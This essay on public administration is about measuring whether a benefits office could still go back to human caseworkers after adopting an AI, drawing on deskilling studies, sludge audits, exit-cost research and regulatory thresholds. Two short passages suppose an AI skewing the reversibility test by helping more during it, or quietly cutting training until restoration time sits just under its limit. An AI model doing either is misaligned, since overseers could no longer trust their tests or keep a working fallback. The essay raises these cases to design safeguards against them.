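The faster people lose a skill once an AI does the work, the more often the office must repeat these measurements. The evidence on how fast this happens is recent and patchy.

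The most worrying result comes from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology), compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

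The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), and busier doctors may find less. Even with AI switched on, the detection rate was about 25 per cent, lower than in the first period, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had also changed. The study covered nineteen doctors, all experienced, and didn't follow them long enough to show whether their performance would recover after a spell without AI.

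Margondai and colleagues group this study with others, including one in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory, both at a single point in time and over three years. They call the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive" because several of the studies are preprints or correlations in which cause and effect could run the other way, since people with a poor sense of direction may use navigation more.

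Shen and Tamkin (2026) avoid that problem with a randomised trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50 per cent in a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. People who asked the AI for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but this comparison wasn't randomised because they chose how to use it. The trial lasted about an hour and measured how much people learned. It didn't measure whether people lost skills they already had, so it bears most directly on new caseworkers who train with the AI and have never decided claims without it.

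*Echoes of AI* (2025), by Borg and colleagues, reports more reassuring results from a study of 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, other developers were randomly assigned the resulting code and extended it without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developers had used AI. But a small application is much easier to take over than a system that has grown for ten years, and developers who used assistants to add one feature had less opportunity to lose track of the code than people who leave most of the writing to an AI.

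The two programming studies found different effects on speed. In the study by Borg and colleagues, AI cut the median time for the first task by about 30 per cent, whereas Shen and Tamkin found no significant saving, most likely because their participants were learning an unfamiliar tool and some spent a long time composing questions. The results on skill are easier to reconcile, because Borg and colleagues tested whether a stranger could take over the work, while Shen and Tamkin tested whether the person who had done it understood it. AI could help people produce work that a stranger can easily take over, even if they can't explain it themselves.

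The benefits office should therefore measure both whether its files are clear and whether its own caseworkers remain competent, because neither establishes the other. Given the colonoscopy result, three months is a sensible first interval for rechecking the caseworkers, and the office could lengthen it if their performance holds up.

### Whether the AI's own help counts

The office's mandate does not yet specify whether the AI may help with the return to human decisions. The AI might know more about the current claims than anyone in the office. It could explain its past decisions, coach the caseworkers and sort the backlog. With that help, the office might be back at its floor in 12 days instead of 28.

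The drafters can run the test with the AI cooperating, with a different AI, or with no AI. The times below are invented, except for the 28 days calculated above.

| Help allowed after the decision | Time to restore | What a pass establishes | When the result would not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI itself | 12 days | The office can make a planned change while its AI works properly | The AI is faulty, unavailable or untrustworthy |
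| A different AI | 20 days | The office does not depend on this AI or its supplier | Both AIs share a fault, a supplier or a data centre |
| No AI | 28 days | The office's own people and documents are enough | The people or documents have changed since the test |

A test with the AI cooperating suits an office that might leave for ordinary reasons, such as price. It is a poor basis for the mandate, since the office may want to leave because it no longer trusts the AI's account of its own decisions. It also gives the AI control over the result. If the AI helped more during the test than afterwards, the option would look easier to use than it was.

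A different AI removes that problem only if it is independent of the first. Two products from different companies may run on the same underlying model, and a second AI trained on the first one's decisions may have picked up its mistakes. The drafters would also have to limit what the second AI does, because if it decides the claims, the office has changed supplier without returning to human decisions.

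The best rule for this office is to allow no AI help after the decision to return, but to count anything an AI did beforehand that people can use without the AI. The AI may write manuals, record its reasons for unusual decisions and train caseworkers for years. The office has that knowledge itself when a newcomer can decide claims from the manuals, or when a caseworker who learned from the AI can work with it switched off. The rule lets the AI help keep the option open, and it prevents the office from relying on knowledge that could disappear as the Fogbank team's did.

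One objection is that a ban on all AI is artificial, because in a few years almost every office program may contain some, and an office in a real emergency would use whatever help it could get. If several independent AIs were cheap and easy to obtain, the 28-day figure would overstate the difficulty, and the office might pay for training it would never need. The drafters can partly answer this objection by banning help with the substance of claims while allowing spelling checkers and search. An office that feared only the collapse of its supplier could reasonably use a test that allows a different AI. But the benefits office also has to allow for a fault that several AIs share, so it should judge the option by the figure without AI.

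It should also publish the other two figures. If the time without AI rose from 28 days to 60 while the time with the AI's help stayed at 12, the office could still leave with the AI's help but would be losing the ability to leave without it.

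## Measuring friction: paperwork, discouragement and dependence on other people

The benefits office could have enough time, money and trained caseworkers to return to human decisions and still not do it, because the director gives up after the third committee meeting. This friction is harder to quantify than the cost of retraining, partly because it takes several forms.

Researchers who study how citizens deal with governments call much of this friction administrative burden, meaning whatever makes those dealings onerous. In 2015 Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey divided it into three kinds of cost, which ABICAP, an Irish research project, summarises. Learning costs are the effort of finding out about a service and whether it applies to you. Compliance costs are the effort of following the rules, filling in forms and supplying documents. Psychological costs include stigma, stress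 and a sense of lost autonomy. Software can impose psychological costs too, such as when a companion chatbot reproaches a user for saying goodbye.

Taking an option may also bring social pressure or depend on what other people do. A manager who proposes going back to human decisions may get a reputation for opposing progress. Even if she doesn't mind that, she still needs the housing department to keep accepting letters from caseworkers.

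Learning costs are easy to confuse with know-how. An hour spent looking for the right form is a learning cost, whereas a month spent relearning how to decide disability claims counts under know-how. The hour also counts as time, so an auditor adding up exercise costs must enter it only once.

The office would use its own option at most once. Friction is easier to study in an option that many people use, so suppose the office also lets any claimant ask for a caseworker, rather than the AI, to decide her claim.

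### The New South Wales sludge audit

Behavioural scientists call excessive or unjustified friction "sludge". Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, proposed that organisations audit it, and the government of New South Wales in Australia developed a method. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* (2021) describes its two parts, an audit of time and cost and a rating of the user's experience. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, helped to spread the method abroad. Together with the OECD's account in *Spotting the sludge*, this gives four steps:

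1. Auditors map the journey by listing everything a person does, from looking for the service to getting a result.
2. They estimate how long each action takes and what that time costs the user and the government.
3. They score each action against a rubric for actions of that type, such as gathering documents or navigating a website.
4. They look for psychological costs, and for groups of people whose journey is different or harder.

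The OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024), which presents ten case studies of such audits, splits psychological costs into four. Search costs arise when information is outdated or unclear, and decision costs when people can't tell their options apart. Cognitive costs are the mental effort of understanding and meeting the requirements. Emotional costs include stigma, anxiety and feeling powerless. (The OECD's search costs are roughly what Moynihan, Herd and Harvey count as learning costs, so an auditor should choose one scheme and keep to it.)

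Here is what an audit of the claimant's option might produce, with invented figures and a score from 1 (easy) to 5 (very hard).

| What the claimant does | Her time | Main psychological cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds out that she can ask for a caseworker | 30 minutes | Search | 4 |
| Works out whether asking will delay her payment | 20 minutes | Decision | 5 |
| Gathers documents and fills in the form | 100 minutes | Cognitive | 3 |
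| Waits ten days and telephones to check | 30 minutes | Emotional | 4 |

She spends 180 minutes in all, which is worth $60 at $20 an hour. If a clerk spends half an hour on her request at $30 an hour, it costs the office another $15. Working out whether her payment will be late takes the least time but scores worst, and a claimant with rent due on Friday may well give up at that step.

The New South Wales unit reports a before-and-after result for a government programme called Free Trees. After an audit, officials cut the time customers spent on the process by 73 per cent, a saving the unit valued at 213 Australian dollars per order. If it valued every hour equally, the time a customer spent on each order was worth about 292 dollars (213 ÷ 0.73) before the change and about 79 dollars afterwards.

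Galassi and Owers present more recent results in *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, a 2025 presentation on the work of the unit and of Heritage NSW, the state agency that protects historic sites. By then the unit had helped carry out more than 110 audits and had about 33 rubrics. The first audit at Heritage NSW led the agency to automate part of its advice to local councils on building applications, which cut processing time by 41 hours.

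Heritage NSW had already improved on its main measure, the share of permits issued on time, from 40 per cent in 2022 to its target of 90 per cent in 2024. But its processes were still inconsistent and its staff were burning out, problems that an auditor who looked only at punctuality would have missed. One employee who tried to nominate an item for the state's heritage register found the process, which another team ran, nearly impossible to navigate despite working for the agency.

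Galassi and Owers also describe ten government teams that audited their complaint procedures at the same time. The time people needed for the same stage varied widely between teams. Such comparisons show an auditor what is achievable. If a claimant needs three hours to ask for a caseworker at one office and 40 minutes at another, the first office has to explain the difference.

Friction can also come from what people expect. Brazil's government receives more than 105 million requests a year from people locked out of their digital accounts. Automation handles 97 per cent of them smoothly, which leaves about three million, and the remaining barriers mostly affect vulnerable people. The OECD reports that, in what appears to be the same service, auditors found a message near the end of the process telling people to expect a 48-hour wait. People gave up, although the real wait was under 30 minutes,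 so measuring only the actual wait would have missed the problem.

### What it costs to leave alone

A sludge audit follows one person through a process, so it can easily miss burdens that depend on what other people do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured such burdens for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

The researchers recruited American college students online and asked what it would take for them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The main samples had 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users. Each student considered three situations: leaving alone; leaving when the researchers had also asked every other participating student at their university to leave; and choosing whether everyone, including the student, would leave or stay.

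| Situation | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | want $59 | want $47 |
| Leaving when the researchers have asked the others to leave too | want $40 | want $36 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $28 | would pay $10 |

The students had a reason to answer honestly. When students priced leaving on their own, the researchers would pick one student at each university, and a computer would draw a random offer. If the offer was above her price, she would get the full offer, so she gained nothing by exaggerating. For the choice about everyone, one randomly chosen student would decide for all the participants, and the researchers would pay the others what they had asked for. That choice would take effect only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of that at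 about 45 per cent.

The averages also give an estimate of what it costs to be left out. Write *u*(1, *X*) for the value a user gets from being on TikTok while other people are on it, and *u*(0, *X*) for the value of being off it while they stay. Set the value of a world where nobody uses TikTok at zero. Then the price for leaving alone is

*u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*) = 59,

and the answer about everyone leaving gives *u*(1, *X*) = −28. So *u*(0, *X*) = −28 − 59 = −87. Being the only one off TikTok for four weeks is $87 worse, on average, than having nobody on it. For Instagram the figure is −10 − 47 = −57 dollars.

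The Instagram result is less clear than the averages suggest. Only 48 per cent of its users preferred everyone to leave, compared with 64 per cent for TikTok, and the median Instagram user still wanted about $10 in compensation. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to take part, and many of those who refused said they feared missing out or didn't want to be away while their friends were still there. The averages therefore probably exclude the people who would find it hardest to leave on their own.

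The questions may have pushed people towards wanting everyone to leave. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues put the same questions to 252 users of map and navigation apps. Those users still wanted a large payment to lose the apps even if everyone else lost them too, presumably because a map is useful whether or not your friends have one. The published version (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025, *American Economic Review*) also reports that users' welfare is positive by the standard measure but negative once it includes the cost of being left out.

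People may therefore ask a high price for leaving a product either because they like it or because they dread being the only one without it, and only the dread is friction. An auditor can separate the two by asking people whether they would leave alone and whether they would leave if others did too. Suppose the director of the benefits office would not be the only one to return to human decisions, because the minister would ask why her claimants wait longer than those in the next town. If she would return to them alongside the neighbouring offices, an agreement among the offices might help her, but more training would not help much.

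### Whether everyone could leave at once

Leaving TikTok gets easier when other people leave, but some options get harder, or disappear, as more people use them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described an extreme case in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them could pick it up, open the door and walk out, but the door lets only one person through and then locks for good. Nobody tries. Cohen held that each person is free to leave, since nobody would stop whoever went for the key, but only on condition that the others don't use the same freedom. He considered the group collectively unfree because they cannot all leave.

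Cohen thought British workers were in a similar position. Most of them could stop being workers by starting a small business, because there were more openings than people trying to take them. But there were far too few openings for all workers, so they suffered what he called collective unfreedom. One can object that the people in the room are not free even individually, because each one's exit depends on what the other nine choose to do. An auditor can record both how many people could use the option and what each of them needs the others to do or not do, without settling that dispute.

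Any one of the 10,000 claimants can exercise the right to a caseworker. But if they all ask in the same week, 3,000 will have to wait, because the office has 140 qualified caseworkers who decide 50 claims each.

It can also happen between offices. Suppose ten offices use the same AI, and each would need 28 days to retrain its caseworkers without the AI's help. Before retraining can start, the ministry's only technician has to spend two days at the office reopening the old claims system. The *k*th office that she visits reaches its service floor on day

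2*k* + 28.

The first office finishes on day 30, which is its limit. The second takes 32 days and the tenth takes 48. If ten auditors each examined one office and assumed that the others would stay with the AI, all ten would report that the option was practically available, but only one office could use it in time.

An option often doesn't have to work for everyone at once. A city doesn't need a fire service that could attend every house on the same night, which would be extremely expensive, because fires in different houses mostly start for separate reasons. But a fault in the AI that the ten offices share could make all of them want to leave in the same week. To prepare for that, the ministry could hire nine more technicians or keep the old system running everywhere. If each office would leave only for reasons of its own, such as a new director's preferences, one technician is probably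 enough.

### What each measure misses

An auditor who wants a number for friction has four obvious candidates.

| Measure | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate among those who try | Finding where people give up | People who never start |
| Hours spent | Comparing paperwork between services | Fear, shame and the effort of people who quit early |
| Payment demanded | Putting social and emotional costs in one unit | Whether people like what they have or dread leaving it |
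| Survey ratings | Finding confusion and stress | People who never tried, or who are used to bad service |

The completion rate can rise while an option becomes harder to use. Suppose 100 claimants a month ask for a caseworker and 80 get one, a rate of 80 per cent. The office then moves the instructions for asking to a page that few people find. Now only 40 claimants ask, mostly the persistent ones, and 36 get a caseworker. The rate has risen to 90 per cent, but fewer than half as many claimants get a caseworker as before.

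Complaint counts are no more reliable. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026) lists both increases and decreases in complaint numbers among the effects of sludge. It also reports that an early-education regulator received fewer requests to review its decisions after making its letters clearer and acknowledging people's bad experiences. People probably made fewer requests because they understood the decisions better, but a frightening letter would also have reduced requests. Records of completed complaints can be ambiguous too. An audit at the state's revenue office found that customers thought staff were still working on complaints that the staff had marked as resolved.

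Payments are also hard to compare between people because a dollar means more to a poor claimant than to a rich one. If one claimant would complete the form for $20 and another wants $200, the second does not necessarily face ten times the friction. It is safer to compare the payments the same person would require in two situations, as Bursztyn and colleagues did.

The best single measure is probably the completion rate among randomly chosen people whom the auditor asks to try, because it also counts people who would never have started on their own. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit recommends something similar, in which outsiders lodge a test complaint and then answer questions such as how easy it was to find the form. But volunteers who know they are in a test may persist longer than a tired claimant would, and staff who know about it may be more helpful, which is a reason to make some of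 the attempts unannounced. Such a test would also reveal little about social pressure, because testers have no colleagues to disappoint. The auditor still needs interviews, or the two questions about leaving alone and leaving together, to measure that pressure.

### Friction that protects people

Some friction is useful. The New South Wales unit gives the example that nobody should be able to delete every file on a computer with one click. A claimant might ask for a caseworker in anger without realising that this will delay her payment, and a director might order a return to human decisions after one bad newspaper story. An AI that removed every obstacle to using an option could make both mistakes more common.

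Some friction may serve a purpose, which is a real objection to minimising all of it, but this doesn't show that any particular obstacle is useful. Galassi describes agencies that try to keep out ineligible people by making application forms difficult. In her experience, this doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of them getting through and just makes the process harder for everyone. Companies also defend friction as protection, as Apple has done with the extra steps for installing apps from outside its own store. "Sludge" covers only unjustified friction, so an auditor who sets out to measure it has to judge each obstacle before measuring it. It is better to record all the friction first and then ask which parts are useful.

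Useful friction stops mistaken choices much more often than considered ones. An auditor can test for this where many people use an option. The OECD recommends evaluating changes to a service with randomised trials, or with before-and-after comparisons where a trial is too demanding. The office could randomly assign claimants who ask for a caseworker to one of three versions of the form, and count a request as mistaken if the claimant switches back to the AI within a month. The figures below are invented.

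| Version of the form | Requests completed per 100 started | Later reversed | Not reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| A page that explains the likely delay and asks for confirmation | 85 | 3 | 82 |
| A signed letter, sent by post | 70 | 11 | 59 |

The explanatory page prevents 9 mistakes and loses 6 requests that people would have stood by, while the letter prevents 1 mistake and loses 29, so the letter is clearly useless friction. Whether the page is worth keeping depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a claimant can switch back the next day without losing anything, the office could drop the page and let people correct their own mistakes. If a mistake costs her a month's payment, the page is well worth the 6 lost requests, though the office should check whether those 6 people misunderstood it.

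Reversals are an imperfect sign of a mistake. Some claimants will switch back because the caseworkers were slow, and others will regret their choice but not reverse it. The AI could also influence the result if it wrote the messages claimants received during the month.

The office cannot run such a trial on its own return to human decisions, because it may never make that return. The auditor instead has to ask what mistake each step should prevent, whether the step would catch it, and whether something quicker would work as well. A second manager's signature takes an hour and might stop a director from spending $2.6m in a panic. Approval by a board that meets once a month could take up to 30 days, the office's entire limit. Letting three board members decide by telephone within a day would avoid most of that delay and still give the decision the board's scrutiny.

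The auditor can also look at how the office adopted the AI. If handing 10,000 claims a week to the AI took one signature and taking them back requires five, someone should have to explain the difference. There may be a good reason. For example, the ministry may have tightened its rules after a costly mistake during the first changeover, in which case the auditor can check whether the four extra people would have caught it.

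## Setting thresholds and combining the measures

Someone has to decide how much exercise cost is too much before measurements of it can show whether an option is practically available. The benefits office already has a limit of 30 days, based on the delay claimants can bear, and a limit of $3m, based on the size of its reserve. It still has to decide whose costs count, and whether saving money can make up for a delay.

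### Whose costs count

The return to human decisions has one exerciser, the office. The claimants' option of asking for a caseworker has thousands, and some of them find it much harder than others. Suppose that 90 claimants in every 100 need 150 minutes to ask, while the other ten, who read poorly or have no telephone, need 450. The average is

(90 × 150 + 10 × 450) ÷ 100 = 180 minutes,

so the option would pass a limit of 200 minutes on the average. Now suppose the AI redesigns the form, which cuts the time to 120 minutes for the 90 but raises it to 600 for the ten. The average falls to 168 minutes, although one claimant in ten now needs ten hours.

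A limit on the worst-placed tenth would catch this, but the result also depends on who is still in the group. If the ten stop claiming benefits, the slowest tenth of the remaining claimants need only 120 minutes, and the option looks much better.

The drafters can avoid both problems by describing a reference exerciser, a person or body whose burden in using the option decides whether it passes. For the claimants' option, this might be someone who works on weekdays, reads at the level of a twelve-year-old and has a telephone but no computer. The description stays the same whoever is claiming, and an auditor can recruit people who fit it. Patent law uses a similar idea, the skilled reader.

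But the drafters might describe a reference exerciser who is too capable. An AI could also make the process easy for that person and leave it hard for others, such as a deaf claimant who can't use the telephone. It seems best to choose several reference exercisers from among the worst-placed claimants and to keep publishing the times for everyone else. For the office's own option, the reference exerciser should be the office in an ordinary bad week, with the usual number of caseworkers off sick and a director who joined after the AI was introduced.

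Britain has a threshold like this for access to cash. In a 2023 policy statement, the UK government set the maximum distance to free cash services at one mile for the vast majority of people in mainly urban areas and three miles in mainly rural ones. At least 95 per cent of the population already lived within these distances. BBC News' *Banks face fines if they breach rules on access to cash* reports that the Treasury chose the distances to maintain existing coverage.

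The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, enforces the policy. Its rules, set out in *PS24/8* (2024), came into force on 18 September 2024 and require certain banks and building societies to assess and fill significant gaps in access to cash. They apply to 14 large firms, according to Freshfields' *New access to cash rules published by the FCA* (2024). The rules only "have regard to" the Treasury's statement, so the distances guide what counts as reasonable provision but don't guarantee anyone a cash machine within a mile.

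The FCA's *Access to cash coverage in the UK 2024 Q2* estimates that 97.3 per cent of the urban population lived within a mile of a free place to deposit cash, and 98.0 per cent of the rural population within three miles. About one urban resident in 37 therefore lived more than a mile away. The distance thresholds also don't account for differences in mobility. A mile is a short walk for most adults but may be impossible for someone who can barely leave the house. Assessing access for a reference exerciser with limited mobility would show difficulties that the coverage figures don't include.

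The Treasury's method starts from existing coverage, so firms can meet the limit from the first day, but it also builds in any existing problems. If many claimants already found it too hard to reach a caseworker when the office adopted the AI, a limit set at that level would only stop access from getting worse.

### Separate caps or one total

Suppose the office could restore human decisions for $1m, but it would take 60 days, which exceeds the 30-day cap. Some managers might still want to accept this option because it costs $1.6m less than the current plan.

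To compare the plans, the managers need to set a price for each day of delay. Suppose they choose $50,000, which is $350,000 a week, or $35 for each of the 10,000 claims that arrive each week. A restoration that reaches both the 30-day and $3m caps would then total 30 × $50,000 + $3m = $4.5m, which they could adopt as a combined limit. The table applies both tests to four possible restorations.

| Restoration | Days | Money | Cost of delay | Total | Meets both caps | Total within $4.5m |
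|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 28 | $2.6m | $1.4m | $4.0m | yes | yes |
| Slow and cheap | 60 | $1.0m | $3.0m | $4.0m | no | yes |
| Slightly late and very cheap | 31 | $0.5m | $1.55m | $2.05m | no | yes |
| At both caps | 30 | $3.0m | $1.5m | $4.5m | yes | yes |

The slow restoration has the same total as the current plan but would be much worse for claimants. They would go 72 days without a reliable service, including the time to notice the fault and decide what to do, which is well over the 42 days they can bear. A constant price per day is wrong here because the sixtieth day of waiting does more harm than the first. The office would also keep the $1.6m it saved, while claimants bore the harm from the delay.

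Separate caps on time and cost can also give silly results. For example, they can reject a restoration that takes 31 days and costs $0.5m but accept one that takes 30 days and costs $3m, which hardly anyone would prefer.

The office can use both separate caps and a limit on the combined total. Caps should apply wherever one measure, such as delay, can make the option impractical by itself. The combined limit is useful for options within the caps, provided it is lower than the sum of the caps. For example, a combined limit of $4.2m would still allow the current plan but would reject a restoration that reached both caps. To keep the 31-day case from failing automatically, the managers could let a named official approve small breaches publicly, with reasons.

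### Adding up different kinds of difficulty

Know-how and friction are harder to put in dollars than delay. Computer security has a method of adding up different kinds of effort without doing so. Under the evaluation methodology of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for testing secure products, evaluators give points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that someone would need to exploit each weakness. The total is the "attack potential" required.

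FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, lists the resulting categories of attack potential as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. A product tested against Basic attackers fails if such an attacker could exploit a weakness in it. Evaluators still report weaknesses that only a more capable attacker could exploit, but the product doesn't fail because of them. The attacker's level works much like a reference exerciser.

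GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, gives point ranges for four of the factors. The last column lists what an auditor could rate instead when assessing the return to human decisions.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points | Equivalent for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) | Time to restore |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) | Skills the staff need |
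| Knowledge | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) | Whether the instructions are in the manual or known to only a few people |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) | How often the people who must approve the return are available |

The equipment column would cover the old claims system and the caseworkers' computers. The office would have to add separate columns for money and discouragement. It would also have to reverse the test, because security evaluators look for a high score, which means an attack is difficult, and an option is easier to use when its score is low.

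The method's weakness is that a low score in one column offsets a high score in another. If equipment scores are equal, a return that takes more than six months but needs no special skill, knowledge or opportunity gets the same total as one that takes less than a week but needs multiple experts and a difficult opportunity. The first gets 19 points for time, and the second gets 1 for time, 8 for expertise and 10 for opportunity. An office with those experts on its staff could use the second, but neither the office nor the claimants could wait for the first.

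Adding points can understate difficulty when one requirement is nearly impossible and the rest are easy. This error matters more for options than for security. A security evaluator who overestimates how feasible an attack is will be too cautious, but an auditor who overestimates how easy an option is to use may pass one that nobody could use.

Security evaluators have a partial remedy, since GlobalPlatform also rates an attack "not practical" if nobody could carry it out in a useful time. An auditor could do the same for each column and fail any option rated "not practical" in any column, whatever its total.

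Smartcard evaluators also score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) explains that they then add the two scores, because a complete attack needs both. For options, it is often better to keep the scores separate. If ten offices use the same AI, the first to stop using it has to work out how, and the other nine may be able to follow its notes. A score for repeating the process would understate the work for the first office.

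### The chance of meeting every limit

An office can have a good record on each limit and a poor record overall. Suppose it has four limits, one each for time, money, know-how and friction, and a 90 per cent chance of meeting each. If the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656,

or about 66 per cent. A third of its attempts would fail on something. To have a 90 per cent chance of meeting all four, it would need about a 97.4 per cent chance of meeting each.

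In practice the chances won't be independent, because a shortage of know-how causes delay and delay costs money. In ten full trials, the office might miss the deadline once, overspend once and have too few competent caseworkers once, and the housing department might refuse to cooperate once. The office would then have met each limit in nine trials. It would have met all four limits in only six trials if the failures happened in different trials, but in nine if they all happened in the same one.

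It is hard to guess whether an office will meet all four limits more or less often than 66 per cent of the time. A supplier's collapse could cause all four failures at once, which would make meeting all four limits more common. A manager who pays for overtime to meet the deadline may exceed the budget instead, which would make it less common.

The threshold should therefore apply to the chance of meeting every limit in the same attempt. For the benefits office, that means reaching 8,000 decisions a week within 30 days for no more than $3m, with staff who can do the work without the AI and with the approvals and cooperation the office needs. The office could require this to happen nine times in ten. An auditor who has too few full trials can simulate more from the records, but should keep the results from each trial together. Drawing the time from one trial and the cost from another would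 again treat time and cost as independent.

### Making it as easy to leave as to join

Thirty days is an absolute limit because it doesn't depend on how long it took to adopt the AI. A relative limit compares how hard it is to leave with something else, such as how hard it was to join. The US "click-to-cancel" rule for subscriptions is an example.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, has had a rule on this kind of selling since 1973. It covers plans in which a company regularly sends goods and bills customers who don't refuse them in time, as Mondaq's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) explains. In October 2024 the FTC extended the rule to subscriptions and other recurring charges. The new version required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up and to offer it through the same medium, according to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment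 On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026). For example, a customer who joined online would not have to telephone to leave.

A federal appeals court struck down the new version in July 2025, shortly before the FTC was to start enforcing it on 14 July. According to MS Law Group (2025), the court did so because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis required for rules with an economic effect of more than $100m. The decision therefore doesn't show that the court objected to comparing leaving with joining.

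Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* (2026) reports that the FTC formally restored the older rule in February 2026. In March, the FTC asked for comments on a possible replacement. It would have to publish a proposed rule and take another round of comments before issuing a final version, according to National Law Review's *Click to Join, Hard to Leave* (2026). By early October it had apparently not published a proposal. The information it has requested includes cancellation times broken down by method and percentile, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026).

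The FTC can still act against difficult cancellations under other laws. One of them requires online sellers to offer a "simple" way to stop recurring charges, which is an absolute but vague standard. Kelley Drye counts five litigated cases and six separate settlements over such subscriptions since January 2025. Roughly 30 states have also acted, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). New York City chose the relative standard for a rule due to take effect on 1 October 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

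A relative limit works well for subscriptions because regulators don't have to choose a number of minutes for every product. It also discourages companies from making cancelling harder, because they would have to make joining harder too and would lose customers.

Neither advantage carries over fully to the benefits office. If installing the AI took 18 months, a return that took 18 months would be as quick as joining but far too slow for claimants. The office also joined only once, so it doesn't have to keep the joining process easy to attract anyone. A relative limit can also be too strict. If a supplier had set up the AI in an afternoon, the limit would require the office to retrain its caseworkers in an afternoon.

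The office should therefore keep absolute limits for time, money and know-how, and use a relative limit for paperwork and approvals. For example, removing the AI should normally take no more signatures than adopting it did.

### Two faults in an automation protocol

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a protocol for deciding whether to hand a role to an AI. They work at the AI laboratory of Santander, a Spanish bank, but the protocol is not the bank's official policy. An analyst first checks that automation would save at least 15 per cent, then scores the role from 0 to 1 on exposure to regulation and on the risks of losing unwritten knowledge, resilience and public trust. The AI may take over fully only if all four scores are below 0.70 and their weighted average is below 0.60.

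Adding the average to the caps is useful because it stops an organisation from approving a role that is close to the limit on every risk. A role that scored 0.65 on each risk would pass all four caps but fail on the average. The caps, in turn, limit how far a low score on one risk can make up for a high score on another.

However, two of the formulas would work badly as measures of whether an option was still practically available. One divides the cost of bringing back human oversight by €500,000 and counts anything above 1 as 1. This result is 20 per cent of the regulation score, which is 30 per cent of the average. A rise in the cost from zero to €500,000 therefore adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the average, but a further rise to €50m adds nothing. The benefits office's cost of $2.6m is already well past the maximum, so a rise to $26m would not change its score. A better formula would fail the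 role outright above a stated cost, or add the same number of points each time the cost doubled.

The other fault concerns manual backups. The analyst enters 0.3 if one exists and 0.7 if it doesn't. After the protocol's weighting and rescaling, having a backup lowers the resilience score by 0.10, so a role that scored 0.75 without one would score 0.65 with one and pass the cap. An office whose manual has sat unused in a cupboard for ten years gets the same credit as one whose caseworkers use theirs to decide real claims every week, so the score measures nominal availability. The analyst could instead enter the time to restore from the latest trial, and count a backup as missing if nobody has tested it in the past year.

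A similar problem affects whole processes. The protocol gives a warning when AI does at least 80 per cent of a process, measured by time, unless regulations require human involvement in one of the steps. In Rodríguez Arias and colleagues' example, making a loan has five steps, and a legally required human role in one of them cancels the warning, even if the person in that role doesn't know how to do the other four.

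The protocol is meant to be used before an organisation automates a role, when the staff are still there and a backup is more likely to work. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also acknowledge that the laboratory's staff chose the weights and limits through discussion, and that they have no results yet from checking the protocol against past decisions. But both faults would worsen over time, because reversal costs would grow and unused backups would decay.

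### Costs that settle just below a limit

A pass-or-fail limit gives people no reason to keep a measure well below it. Suppose the AI helps manage the office's training budget, has been told to save money, and must keep the time to restore within 30 days. If that time is 20 days, the AI can save money by cutting refresher courses until it reaches 29 days, and still pass. It has this incentive even if closing the option isn't its goal, and so would a human manager with the same instructions. The rail operator that ran one train a week was in much the same position.

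A cost close to its limit will often exceed it by chance. Suppose restoration times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 days. With an average of 28 days, the office would finish within 30 only about 69 per cent of the time. To do so nine times in ten, it would need an average of no more than

30 − 1.28 × 4 ≈ 25 days.

The 5-day difference is a safety margin. The office can keep 30 days as its limit and treat an average above 25 as a warning that it must act on. Real restorations probably include more very slow cases than a normal distribution would, so the margin should be wider if trials confirm this. It should be wider still if the office wants a 90 per cent chance of meeting all its limits together.

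The margin must also cover changes between audits. If the average grows by half a day a month as caseworkers leave, it will grow by 6 days in a year. An office with yearly audits would need an average of 19 days or less at each audit to stay at or below 25 until the next.

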